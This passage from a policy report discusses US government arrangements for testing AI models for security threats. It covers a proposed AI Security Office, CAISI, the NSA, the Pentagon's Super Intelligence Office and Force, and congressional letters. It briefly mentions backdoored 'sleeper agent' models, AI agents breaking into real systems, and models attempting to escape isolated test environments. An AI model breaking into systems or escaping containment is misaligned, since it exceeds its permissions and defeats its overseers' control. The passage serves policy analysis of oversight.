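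A research agency is well suited to developing detectors, but it would not normally check every important model before release or keep checking later versions. CAISI is better placed to do that because it already has agreements with five developers. The NSA has the hackers for a break-in exercise. The pilot could use all three without a new office, through a joint agreement and a shared account, which are among the most useful parts of Miyazono's design. Rivalry between the agencies might still defeat the arrangement, and someone would have to be in charge. But the case for more money and a single leader is much stronger than the case for another agency.

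### What has the government adopted?

As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have created the AI Security Office. IFP's page for the proposal includes an appeal for people to carry out the projects in its series. Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026) lists two main AI items in the defence part of the February 2026 package, one on technology cooperation with Australia and Britain and one on military laboratories' partnerships with universities and schools. Neither funds tests of AI companies.

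The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office could be confused with the Super Intelligence Force. The Office is the Pentagon's existing AI office under a new name, The Vanguard USA reports. The Force, which President Trump announced in October, coordinates policy between agencies. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity and standards for advanced models, so its report should appear in early 2027. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches. Such a rule would help an investigator who suspected an intruder had altered a model, but it would not reveal a backdoor the company had never noticed.

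Members of Congress are asking for more testing, mostly because AI agents have broken into real systems. In an October letter, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged agencies to test models more rigorously for security threats and for attempts to escape from isolated test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). In December, House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). A programme to find sleeper agents could benefit from this attention, but it would compete for money and experts with tests of what agents do without any trigger.
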